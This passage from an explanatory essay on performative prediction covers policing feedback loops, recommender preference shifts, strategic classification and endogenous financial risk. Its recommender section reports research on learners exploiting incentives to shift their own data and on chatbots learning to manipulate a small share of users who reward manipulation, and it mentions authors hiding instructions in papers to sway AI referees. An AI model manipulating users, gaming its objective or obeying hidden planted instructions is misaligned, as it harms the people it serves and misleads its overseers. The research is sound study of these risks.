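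Always choosing b is stable and gives an average reward of ½ per step. Choosing a on a quarter of steps gives ½ + ε/8, the highest possible average. But a system that retrains in that environment will learn only that b gives more reward, switch to b entirely, and lose the gain. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises the earlier work for pursuing only stable policies, and seeks an algorithm that reaches the optimal one.

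Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy and the objective includes a large enough penalty, with weight λ, that discourages the policy from concentrating on a few states and actions. Even with ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01 for both rewards and transitions, their formula requires λ to exceed about 2 million. The total discounted reward cannot exceed 10 if the reward at each step is at most 1, so rewards would have little effect on the trained policy.

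Much smaller penalties were enough in the experiments. A learner steered a figure across a small grid while other agents, which could override its moves, adapted to its policy. With λ = 1, retraining settled when the other agents reacted gradually but not when they reacted abruptly. The experiments were simulations in which the designers specified how the other agents reacted.

Mixtures solve the problem for forecasts, but only partly for policies. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two tests of a policy. Both add up, over all states, how much an alternative policy would gain by acting differently there. The local test weights each state by how often the deployed policy visits it, and the global test by how often the alternative would. Some mixture of policies always passes the local test, however the environment responds. But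 Mandal constructs an environment in which every mixture fails the global test by at least a fixed margin. It is a chain of states with no reward until the system reaches a good or a bad final state.

The less the transitions can vary, the smaller the margin, but an algorithm that learns only from its own experience cannot remove it. Passing the local test would show that small changes to the automated car's policy can't improve it on the streets the car already drives, but not whether a quite different policy would do better.

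### Assumptions relaxed, effects unmeasured

The original framework assumes that the data depend only on the currently deployed model and that people have fully adapted to it. Researchers have since relaxed these and other assumptions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys versions where people respond to a model's outputs instead of its exact parameters, where several institutions deploy models that affect the same population, and where the loss is not convex. In that last case, the proofs show convergence only to models where the slope of the loss is small.

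In other versions, people adapt gradually, so the data also depend on their own past. Suppose that half of the festival's possible visitors react to a new forecast each year and the rest behave as they did before. With ε = 0.5 and a forecast that stays at 10, average attendance is 12.5 in the first year, 13.75 in the second, and approaches 15 only later. A test after one year would find an error of 2.5, but the error eventually approaches 5. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) studies the same problem for policies, and *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the theory beyond problems whose states fit in a small table.

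The theory has rarely been tested on real data. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map. Most experiments take an existing dataset and add a formula for how people react, often one in which applicants change their features to get a better score. Real reactions are hard to record because an institution that deploys one model sees only the data from that model, people may take years to adapt, and deploying a range of models to record them could be expensive or unethical. The few studies that use real data cover cases like the schools, where a prediction changes a student's outcome but not the student's recorded features.

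The convergence theorem therefore depends on a number, ε, that nobody has measured for a system like the automated car. Comparing the data from two deployed models would give only a lower limit on ε, because ε has to bound the shift between every possible pair of models.

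## When do feedback loops run away?

Crime forecasting is a much-studied case in which using a model changes its data. A police department learns of a crime when a resident reports it or an officer comes across it. Software such as PredPol, which dozens of US departments have used, uses records of these crimes to forecast which small areas of a city will have the most crime, and the department sends patrols there. Officers then record more crime in those areas, partly because they are there to see it, and the next forecast ranks the areas higher still, though crime itself may not have changed. Because the forecast affects which crimes enter the data, the distribution map of the previous section describes the police records rather than crime in the city.

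### Oakland's drug arrests

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this in *To predict and serve?* (2016), reproduced in the AI Incident Database. No city has a complete list of its crimes to compare with police records, so they estimated drug use in Oakland, California, from a national health survey and a synthetic population matching the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly over the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as frequent in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

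Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents for patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same. The algorithm reproduced this pattern from the arrest data without any feedback loop. To study the loop, they assumed that officers find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sends them, and added the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. The predicted crime rate in the targeted areas rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

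The simulation shows what follows if patrols add records, but the 20 per cent is assumed, not measured. The Markup (2021), a news outlet, points out that the study used no predictions that PredPol had actually delivered. PredPol told Mic, for *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it does not forecast drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum responded to a related objection, that PredPol learns from crime reports and not arrests, by saying that the Oakland data were a version of the department's crime reports.

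### Two districts and an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) explain the loop with an urn of red and black balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Every day the department draws a ball at random, sends its one officer to the district of that colour, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the forecast for A and the chance that A gets the patrol.

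Suppose first that the two districts have equal crime rates and that the urn holds 60 red balls and 40 black ones. District A gets 60 per cent of the patrols and so, on average, 60 per cent of the new records. The records match the forecast, as they would for any other split, so every split is performatively stable in the sense of the previous section.

Chance still moves the split at first, but each new ball changes it less than the one before, so it settles. Ensign and colleagues show that the final split is random and follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely. If it starts with ten of each, one of the two districts ends up with more than 60 per cent of the patrols in over a third of cases. If it starts with 60 balls for A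 and 40 for the other district, A's final share averages 60 per cent, so a bias in the old records persists on average.

Now suppose an officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. If the urn holds equal numbers of A and B balls, B gains on average 11 balls for every 10 that A gains. B then gets more patrols, and so an even larger share of the next records. Whatever the mix in the urn, the expected ratio of new B records to new A records is 1.1 times the ratio of B balls to A balls. B's share of the patrols therefore approaches 100 per cent with probability 1, although B has only 52.4 per cent of the crime.

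The theorem describes a limit that may take a very long time to approach. In this example A's records grow roughly as the 10/11th power of B's, so from ten balls each, B reaches a 90 per cent share only after more than 300 billion recorded crimes. At that pace the starting records and early luck matter far more than the runaway. The runaway is faster when crime rates differ more, or when old records are discarded and so no longer dilute the new ones. In a simulation of Oakland's two busiest districts, with 3.69 and 2.82 estimated drug incidents a day, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of vanishing every day. Over 1,000 days the patrols converged on the first district, which had 56.7 per cent of the incidents. PredPol also trains on a limited window of recent data.

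### Discounting what patrols find

The remedy is to give a crime record less weight the more likely officers were to be in the area. After finding a crime, the department draws a second ball from the urn and adds the new record only if the two colours differ. If A gets 90 per cent of the patrols, the department discards 90 per cent of the crimes officers find in A and only 10 per cent of those they find in B. If a share x of patrols goes to A, the chance of adding a red ball (for A) is x · λ_A · (1 − x), where λ_A is the crime rate in A, and the chance of adding a black ball (for B) is (1 − x) · λ_B · x. The ratio of these chances is λ_A to λ_B, whatever x is, so the urn converges to the true ratio of crime rates.

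Reports from residents also weaken the loop, since they arrive from both districts wherever the officer goes, but they do not remove it. The table gives the long-run results for two districts, with the third row calculated from Ensign and colleagues' formula.

| Crime rates in A and B | Data in the urn | B's share of crime | B's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Patrol finds | 50% | Any value, depending on the starting records and chance |
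| 10% and 11% | Patrol finds | 52.4% | 100% |
| 10% and 11% | Patrol finds and residents' reports, equally weighted | 52.4% | 53.6% |
| 10% and 11% | Patrol finds, discounted | 52.4% | 52.4% |

A department can apply the remedy by filtering the records that go into the forecasting software, without changing the software itself. In 300 simulated years with PredPol's algorithm, the unfiltered forecasts varied widely from run to run, while the filtered ones fluctuated around the correct ratio.

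The remedy corrects for how often officers visit a district, but not for what they do there. If A and B have equal crime rates but officers in B record twice as large a share of the crimes they encounter, the discounted urn will settle on sending B two-thirds of patrols. Residents' reports can be skewed too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which districts that reported a smaller share of their crimes got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their actual crime rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if records do not track true crime rates. The remedy also corrects an extreme split slowly, because when A gets 99 per cent of the patrols, the department discards almost everything it finds there and seldom visits B.

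### What happened on real patrols

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers got a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. PredPol's algorithm chose the boxes on randomly selected days and a police analyst chose them on the others, and the officers did not know which. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day (p = 0.70).

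Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on days when the algorithm chose them, as a feedback loop would require. But more crime also happened there, and arrests per crime were unchanged in two divisions and fell from 14.9 to 8.5 per cent in the third. The algorithm used only burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims mostly report themselves. Brantingham and two colleagues (two of the three founded PredPol) say pessimism may be warranted for discretionary crimes or arrests.

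The trial is weaker evidence about the feedback loop than about the daily effect of the maps. The algorithm's days and the analysts' days occurred in the same divisions, so crimes recorded on the algorithm's days entered the files the analysts used, and a loop could have affected both kinds of day. Semsar and colleagues note that the trial did not examine how patrols become concentrated after long use.

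Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied a PredPol deployment in a US jurisdiction of over a million people. In November 2019 the police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that the software forecast, which changed the boxes officers saw. PredPol kept computing the old boxes without showing them to anyone, and these served as a comparison. Where officers saw the boxes, serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or nearly 30 per cent. Recorded traffic incidents rose, but the increase was only marginally significant.

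The direction of the loop therefore depends on the type of crime. If patrols deter burglary, fewer burglaries enter the data and the forecast for the box falls, so the loop corrects itself. For offences that officers have to witness, patrols add records to the data and the forecast rises, so the loop reinforces itself. Calls about gunshots also rose, by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, against an average of 0.49. The software used these calls as inputs, so the increase could feed a runaway loop directly. The increase also contradicts the urn model's assumption that reports do not depend on patrols. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell with the patrols, but arrests of Black people did not fall in proportion. Jabri had no data on where patrol cars went, so these are effects of showing officers a box.

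Deterrence is not reliable enough to count on to slow a feedback loop. CrimeSolutions, a US government register of evaluations, rates a Philadelphia field experiment "No Effects". Dedicating unmarked cars to the predicted areas did not significantly reduce property or violent crime, and neither did briefings about those areas.

Removing the software would not remove the loop. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, with 40 or 400 officers who each had an even chance of detecting a crime in their neighbourhood. They found similar feedback under PredPol's algorithm and under hot-spot maps, which show where crime has been densest and which police have long used. Averaged over the period, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in patrol shares in five. Overall, they found that PredPol's bias grew faster, which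 could make it worse in the long run, although the gap in patrol shares grew fastest under maps of the latest month's crime. In some settings the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias in Oakland does not carry over to every city.

The broadest evidence on deployed forecasts comes from The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021), an analysis of more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions. It found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. A feedback loop could produce such differences, but so could biased records or real differences in crime. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), one participant proposed that an independent body weigh the costs and benefits of such tools before police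 deploy them widely.

### Recommenders: changed data or changed people

A recommender system chooses which articles, videos or products to show each user, and usually learns from what they click. If it shows someone mostly football, it will record mostly clicks on football. This is the same loop as in the policing example, and engineers can apply a similar discount by giving each click less weight the more likely the system was to show that item. But the user may also come to like football more. The new clicks then measure the new taste correctly, and no reweighting will recover the old one. The safety specification should define whether such a change is acceptable.

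Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) isolated the first effect in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They simulated users with fixed tastes and retrained recommenders on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced. The users' choices became more alike without giving them more value. Because this happened with fixed tastes, increasingly similar behaviour on a real platform is not by itself evidence that people's tastes have changed.

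Field experiments can test whether people change by asking them directly. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Each platform's sample had more than 20,000 people. Those with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their political polarisation and knowledge did not change significantly.

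In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 US users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithm moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, but those who switched away from it did not move back by a comparable amount. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was off. Turning off a recommender may therefore leave its effects in place, so the null result on Facebook does not show that its feed never changed anyone's political opinions. Both experiments measured political opinions over weeks or months, so they provide little evidence about tastes in music or changes over years.

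### Learners that gain by changing their users

A recommender can raise its accuracy by making people's interests more predictable or, if some users are easier to predict than others, by driving away the rest. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ask when a learning algorithm will exploit this. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. An incentive to cause such a shift is "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent. Like the parked robot, a learner that pursues the incentive does well on the stated measure in a way its designers did not intend.

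Their simplest test asks a learner to predict two random numbers at each step, both with an average of 0. Predicting 0 for each minimises the current expected squared error. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step, and so perfectly predictable. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error now but, if the first number has a variance of 1, removes an expected error of 1 a step later. A learner that minimises only its current error should never accept the extra error now to reduce the later one.

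Ordinary training passed the test almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed. Some learners happened to predict above 0.5, scored better because their earlier predictions had made the task easier, and were copied. Performance was still measured by prediction error, so inspecting that measure would not have revealed the problem.

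This can also happen without selection over longer periods. In a second test the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the present reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1, and the learner is supposed to maximise only the present reward. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, settled on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs without any population. Its previous and current moves were usually the same, so cooperation became associated with the higher reward that earlier cooperation had produced.

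The proposed mitigation, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that any change one learner causes benefits another. It reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its ordinary level in both tests, but cooperation still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and selection at every step.

It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where showing a topic always increased a user's interest in it and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. Below 60 per cent accuracy, it caused less shift than ordinary training, so only the stronger predictors exploited the incentive. These are early results from small models, and the simulated users reacted according to pre-written rules.

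Researchers have since tried to measure and penalise the shift. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues use past interactions to train a model of how users' preferences change, then use it to estimate the shifts a recommender would cause before it is deployed. They define "safe" shifts, such as those that would happen without the recommender's interference, and penalise the recommender for moving users outside them. In simulations, penalised recommenders avoided manipulative shifts and still got people to engage. The method needs a user model that remains accurate for untried recommenders, and somebody has to decide which shifts count as safe.

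Language models trained on user approval have a similar incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulation. Even when only 2 per cent of users did so, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. A test on a small sample of typical users could easily miss this.

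## How do people change when a rule decides about them?

People who know how a rule judges them can change what it measures, and applicants for loans, jobs or school places have good reason to. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, note that even creditworthy Americans routinely open a certain number of credit lines within a set period to improve their credit scores. This is the special case of performative prediction in which the data change because people want something and will spend a limited amount of money or effort to get it. If we know that limit, we can calculate how far the data will move.

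### A published bar

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game with two moves. A decision-maker publishes a rule f. Each person, with features x, can then change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y). The decision-maker tries to classify as many people as possible correctly according to their original features. In one example, a school finds that pupils from homes with many books do well, and starts using the number of books in admissions. Parents who learn this can fill an attic with unread books.

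Suppose a lender's records show that people who score 50 or more usually repay, so it publishes a cutoff of 50. Raising a score by one point costs an applicant 1 unit, and a loan is worth 8 units to them. Applicants who score from 42 to 49 then pay to reach 50. For an applicant at 42, the cost equals the value of the loan. Milli and colleagues assume that this applicant raises their score, while Hardt and colleagues assume that they do not. The lender can select the people it originally wanted by publishing a cutoff of 58 instead. Applicants below 50 would have to pay more than 8 units, so they don't try, and those from 50 to 57 pay to reach 58.

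The table assumes that there is one applicant at each whole score from 0 to 99 and that the 50 applicants who score 50 or more are qualified.

| Published bar | Unqualified applicants accepted | Qualified applicants refused | Cost for all qualified applicants to reach the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 54 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 58 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| 62 | 0 | 4 | 78 |

Milli and colleagues call the average of this cost over qualified people the social burden. At a bar of 58 it is 36/50, or 0.72. They prove that a rule that is more accurate than the best rule that ignores gaming always increases the social burden, provided that it costs more to reach a better expected outcome and nothing to reach a worse one. In this example, raising the bar from 50 to 54 keeps out four unqualified applicants and adds 10 to the total cost for qualified people, while raising it from 54 to 58 keeps out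 four more and adds 26. They therefore recommend a bar somewhere between the two extremes, depending on how much the decision-maker's errors matter.

The social burden includes effort that people would need to make but don't. At a bar of 62, the qualified applicants who score 50 to 53 give up, and the others' effort totals only 36. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) counts only the effort people actually make, and by that measure a bar of 62 looks no worse than one of 58, although it shuts out four qualified people.

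### Gaming or improvement

The lender's correction assumes that an applicant who moves from 42 to 50 is no more likely to repay than before. That is true of someone who opened an extra credit line just to raise their score, but someone who paid off debts may now be as good a risk as a person who started at 50. With a bar of 58, the lender would then refuse people it would want to lend to.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish improvement from gaming by a rule's effect on the outcome itself, such as repayment. A rule leads to improvement if the outcome is better on average after people respond to the rule than before, and to gaming otherwise. In their example, a company prefers job applicants who have contributed to open-source software. This rule raises applicants' skill if contributing makes people better engineers. If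 good engineers merely tend to contribute more, applicants will add contributions without becoming more skilled.

We can't tell whether people will improve or only appear to just from the features a rule uses. Suppose the company judges applicants by a test mark, which reflects skill but does not cause it. Applicants may still become more skilled if learning to program raises the mark with less effort than drilling for the test. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which changing the cause and the mark together takes less effort than changing the mark alone.

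They also prove that designing a rule that leads to improvement is as hard as causal discovery, the task of working out which variables cause which. Data on contributions and skill can look the same whether contributing builds skill or skill leads to contributing, but rewarding contributions improves skill only in the first case. A method that reliably found rules that lead to improvement would have to distinguish the two cases, so its results could be used to work out the causes. The proof holds even if people respond only approximately in their own best interest. *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior* shows that if any reasonable rule can get people to put effort into chosen activities, a simple linear rule can too, but the designer must already know which activities to choose.

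### Paying Kenyans to fool an app

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested with real people whether a rule can account for attempts to game it. Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through phone apps that score applicants on how they use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid rewards, and installed it on the phones of 1,557 volunteers in Nairobi.

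The experiment had three steps:

1. In some weeks participants got no incentive to change their behaviour, which showed how they normally used their phones. The researchers combined these data with a survey to train rules that predicted a person's income, intelligence or overall phone activity.
2. In other weeks the app paid a randomly chosen amount for one behaviour, for example 3 shillings for each text sent. How much people changed showed how costly each behaviour was to manipulate. Sending texts was the cheapest to change, and outgoing calls cost about 17 times as much on the researchers' scale.
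3. Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants whom it classified as, say, high earners. It used either a standard rule or a "strategy-robust" one that allowed for the measured costs. Some participants saw the formula, with sliders to calculate their pay, and the others learned only what the app was trying to guess.

Under the standard rule for income, each outgoing text reduced the payment by 0.395 cents. In the researchers' model, people change a behaviour by the reward for changing it divided by the cost of changing it, so they would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The strategy-robust rule, which relied more on behaviours that are harder to fake, cut the penalty to 0.107 cents, so they would send about 3 fewer.

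The table gives the typical error in dollars, averaged over the three predictions. The average payment was about $3.

| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.00 | 4.93 |
| Strategy-robust | 3.80 | 4.31 |

Showing the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23 per cent. The strategy-robust rule with its formula shown had an error 8 per cent higher than the standard rule with its formula hidden. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of the paper, puts the second figure at 9.3 per cent, with a standard error of 4.2 points. Gaming therefore still raised the error after the correction, but by less than half as much.

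The rules were weak predictors even before anybody tried to fool them. Phone use explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income and in intelligence. It explained 76 per cent of the variation in phone activity, but that is itself a summary of phone use. The experiment also measured how well the app guessed survey answers, not whether borrowers repaid. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to a disclosed formula and that a designer can partly anticipate the response, but the percentages may not apply to a lender with better data and larger loans.

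### When the costs are wrong or unequal

The lender's bar of 58 works because gaining a point is equally hard for everyone. In Kenya, a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier to change their behaviour than one at the 10th. If some loan applicants find it 2.5 times easier to gain a point, they can gain 20 points while the others gain 8, and a bar of 58 lets them in from 38 up. Raising the bar to 70 would keep out everyone below 50, but would also refuse applicants from 50 to 61 who can gain only 8 points. No single bar selects the right people from both groups.

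Hardt and colleagues prove that a decision-maker can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule if costs are separable, meaning that changing one's features from x to y costs max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)). For general costs, finding such a rule is computationally intractable in the worst case. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that separable costs are unrealistic, because they make it free to move in at least one direction between any two sets of features. This is reasonable for a single score, since lowering one's score usually costs nothing. But if one applicant has a high income and another has a long record of punctual payments, it implies that at least one of them could acquire the other's profile for free.

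The cost estimates need not be exact. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network and found that it outperformed a standard classifier even when their cost estimates were substantially wrong and spammers gamed it only a little. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) estimated costs from hypothetical survey questions instead of an experiment. The answers made sending a text look about 100 times as costly as it was. Their model predicts that, when people know the formula, a rule for predicting income based on these answers would still achieve about four-fifths of the accuracy gain that the rule based on measured costs achieves over the standard one. For predicting intelligence, it would achieve none of that gain. They did not test the survey-based rules on participants.

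The correction fails entirely when gaming takes almost no effort. If a point costs 0.1, an applicant can gain 80 points, so the lender would need a bar of 130 on a scale that ends at 99. Screening by language models can come close to this case. *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* considers authors who hide instructions in their papers to bias the AI systems that peer reviewers use. Adding a sentence of hidden text takes almost no effort and does not improve the paper.

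That study is an economic model, not a measurement of how authors behave. If AI reviews are easy to produce but poor, referees may delegate everything to them, and peer review collapses. If journals sometimes detect hidden instructions and only authors with weak papers take the risk, detection reveals which papers are weak, and referees go back to reading some papers themselves. Björkegren and colleagues similarly found in simulations that manipulation can make predictions more accurate if the people who find it easiest are also the ones the decision-maker wants to select.

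### Keeping the rule secret

Many companies keep their rules secret and retrain them from time to time. In Kenya, participants who did not see the formula for income made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what it rewarded, though these changes were too noisy to distinguish from chance. The standard rule stayed accurate because it was secret, for as long as the secrecy lasted.

Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping a decision rule secret "is not a robust solution", because information can leak and outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions. Secrecy also conflicts with laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. And a rule's accuracy while it is secret doesn't show whether it would fail once people knew it.

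Retraining after a rule leaks can be slow. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues chose to show how standard methods can fail, a standard rule's squared error rose from 0.27 to about 3,960 after people adapted. Retraining on all the data so far reduced the error to 626, then 8.4, then 4.4, and it was still 2.1 after a hundred rounds. A rule that accounted for people's adaptation from the start had an error of 1.9, or 10.8 if its designer overestimated the costs of changing behavior by a factor of two and ignored how those costs interact.

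A company can use a strategy-robust rule and also keep it secret. In Kenya this lost almost no accuracy, since the robust rule did slightly better than the standard one even when participants didn't know the formula. Keeping the lender's bar secret would be a mistake, because applicants scoring from 50 to 57 who don't know that the bar is 58 have no reason to raise their scores, and the lender refuses all eight of them.

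### Publishing one rule and using another

In *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026) study institutions that publish one model, θ_D, and make decisions with another, θ_M. People respond to the published model, so the institution's risk is its average loss under θ_M on data from D(θ_D), the distribution that results from their responses. The institution could always publish the model it uses, so the lowest risk it can reach with two models is no higher than the lowest it can reach with one. They prove that it can be lower.

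Suppose the lender publishes a bar of 30 but uses 50. Applicants from 22 to 29 pay to reach 30, those already at 30 or above do nothing, and the lender accepts exactly the 50 qualified applicants. This works whatever a point costs, because nobody aims higher than 30. An auditor who checked only the lender's decisions would find no errors, but eight applicants have spent a total of 36 for nothing, and the lender has refused 28 people who met the published bar. The deception stops working once applicants compare their scores and results.

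Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also propose a measure of how much such deception harms users. They find that users remain poorly protected even if institutions take this harm into account for fear of losing customers or their reputation, and they call for regulation. Because people can be deceived about a rule, the world model in a safety guarantee has to include what they believe the rule is, as well as the rule itself.

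### Limits on how far people can move

Milli and colleagues doubt that people calculate their best response in practice. How much this matters depends on what the lender wants to guarantee. The claim that nobody who started below 50 gets a loan holds as long as no applicant gains more than 8 points, whether or not applicants are rational or know the bar. The claim that everyone who started at 50 or above gets a loan holds only if those applicants know the bar, can gain up to 8 points, and do so when they need to. If the lender overestimates people's ability to respond, the first claim is safer but the second is less likely to be true.

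The upper limit is a domain condition, and it can fail without any change to the rule. If other lenders close and a loan becomes worth 12, applicants from 46 up will pay to reach 58. If instead a new service halves the cost of a point, applicants from 42 up will do so. Neither change appears in the lender's old records, but both appear in its new applications, because people stop raising their scores once they reach the bar. The number of applicants with a score of exactly 58 rises from nine when a loan is worth 8 to thirteen when it is worth 12.

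## Can a widely used risk model create the conditions it assumed away?

The lender in the previous section sets a rule that other people react to, but in financial markets the firms that use a risk model are among those whose behaviour it describes. A bank estimates from past prices how much its holdings could lose on a bad day, and limits its holdings or its borrowing accordingly. The estimate treats price movements as given, but if many firms respond to a fall by selling the same things at the same time, their sales push prices down further than the firms had estimated from past prices.

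Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, call this endogenous risk, meaning risk from shocks that a system generates and amplifies itself, as opposed to exogenous risk, which comes from outside. They argue that the usual risk model treats a market like roulette, where bets don't affect where the ball lands. A market is more like poker, where the outcome depends on what the other players do.

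Their main illustration is London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed violently on its opening day in June 2000. Its engineers had reason to think that thousands of people walking at random would cancel out each other's small sideways pushes. But when the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their stance at the same moment, which moved it more. Later tests showed that each extra person increased the sway only slightly up to 156 people, and sharply beyond that.

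### A bank that has to sell

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 90, so its equity is 10. Its risk model limits its assets to 10 times its equity, and it always holds the maximum. If prices fall by 1 per cent, its assets are worth 99 and its equity is 9. It may now hold only 90, so a loss of 1 forces it to sell 9.

If the bank is small, it does not have to sell again. If all the banks in a market follow the same rule, their sales push the price down again, and they must sell more. The table shows where the selling ends, depending on how far the price drops when the banks sell 1 per cent of their original holdings. It assumes that each sale goes through before it moves the price, and that nobody else starts buying.

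| Price drop per 1% of holdings sold | Total fall in price | Share of holdings sold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 9% |
| 0.05% | 1.8% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 4.3% | 33% |
| 0.2% | 17% | 87% |

In the last row the successive falls are 1, 1.8, 3.0, 4.3 and 4.4 per cent. They shrink after that only because the banks have little left to sell. The falls grow from the start if the price impact exceeds about a ninth of a per cent, just as the festival forecasts diverged when the public reacted too strongly to them. A bank that tests its own holdings against a fall of 1 per cent, assuming nothing else changes, will get the result in the first row, whatever the true price impact is.

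The loop also operates when prices rise. After a rise of 1 per cent, the bank has assets of 101 and equity of 11, so it can buy another 9 of assets. While prices are rising, the rule therefore makes holdings look safe and encourages banks to buy more.

A fixed limit of 10 is milder than what happens in practice. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand point out in *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk* that measured risk rises as prices fall, so firms cut their holdings further. If the limit drops from 10 to 8 after the first fall, the bank with equity of 9 must sell 27 instead of 9. Adrian and Shin (2007), in *Liquidity and Leverage*, found that financial intermediaries behave this way, with high leverage in booms and low leverage in busts. Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin (2001), in *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders*, simulated a market where traders widely adopt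 such risk models. Prices were lower and more volatile than without the models, and had deeper and longer troughs.

Regulators have sometimes suspended a safety test to prevent this. Britain required life insurers to show that they would remain solvent if the stock market fell by a further 25 per cent. After the attacks of September 2001, regulators lifted the requirement for several weeks because insurers might have sold shares into a falling market to meet it.

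### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price by a certain date. An investor who holds shares and a put on them can't lose more than a set amount. In the 1980s, specialist firms offered pension funds the same protection without buying options, by selling shares as prices fell and buying them back as prices rose. They used the theory behind Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's option-pricing formula to calculate how much to sell. They usually sold stock index futures, contracts on the value of a share index, because these were cheaper to trade than the shares.

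The method, called portfolio insurance, works if the fund can trade after every small change in price. Suppose the plan is to sell some shares at 95, more at 90 and more at 85. If the price drops from 95 to 75 with no buyers in between, the fund has to make the later sales at 75 and loses its protection.

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the October 1987 crash, estimated that $60 billion to $90 billion of shares were under portfolio insurance at the time. The typical model required a fund to sell more than 20 per cent of its portfolio after a 10 per cent fall in the market. The market fell by about that much from Wednesday 14 to Friday 16 October, so insurers should have sold at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. On Monday the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 per cent, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Insurers sold about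 $4 billion of index futures that day, 43 per cent of recorded sales excluding those by the futures market's own dealers.

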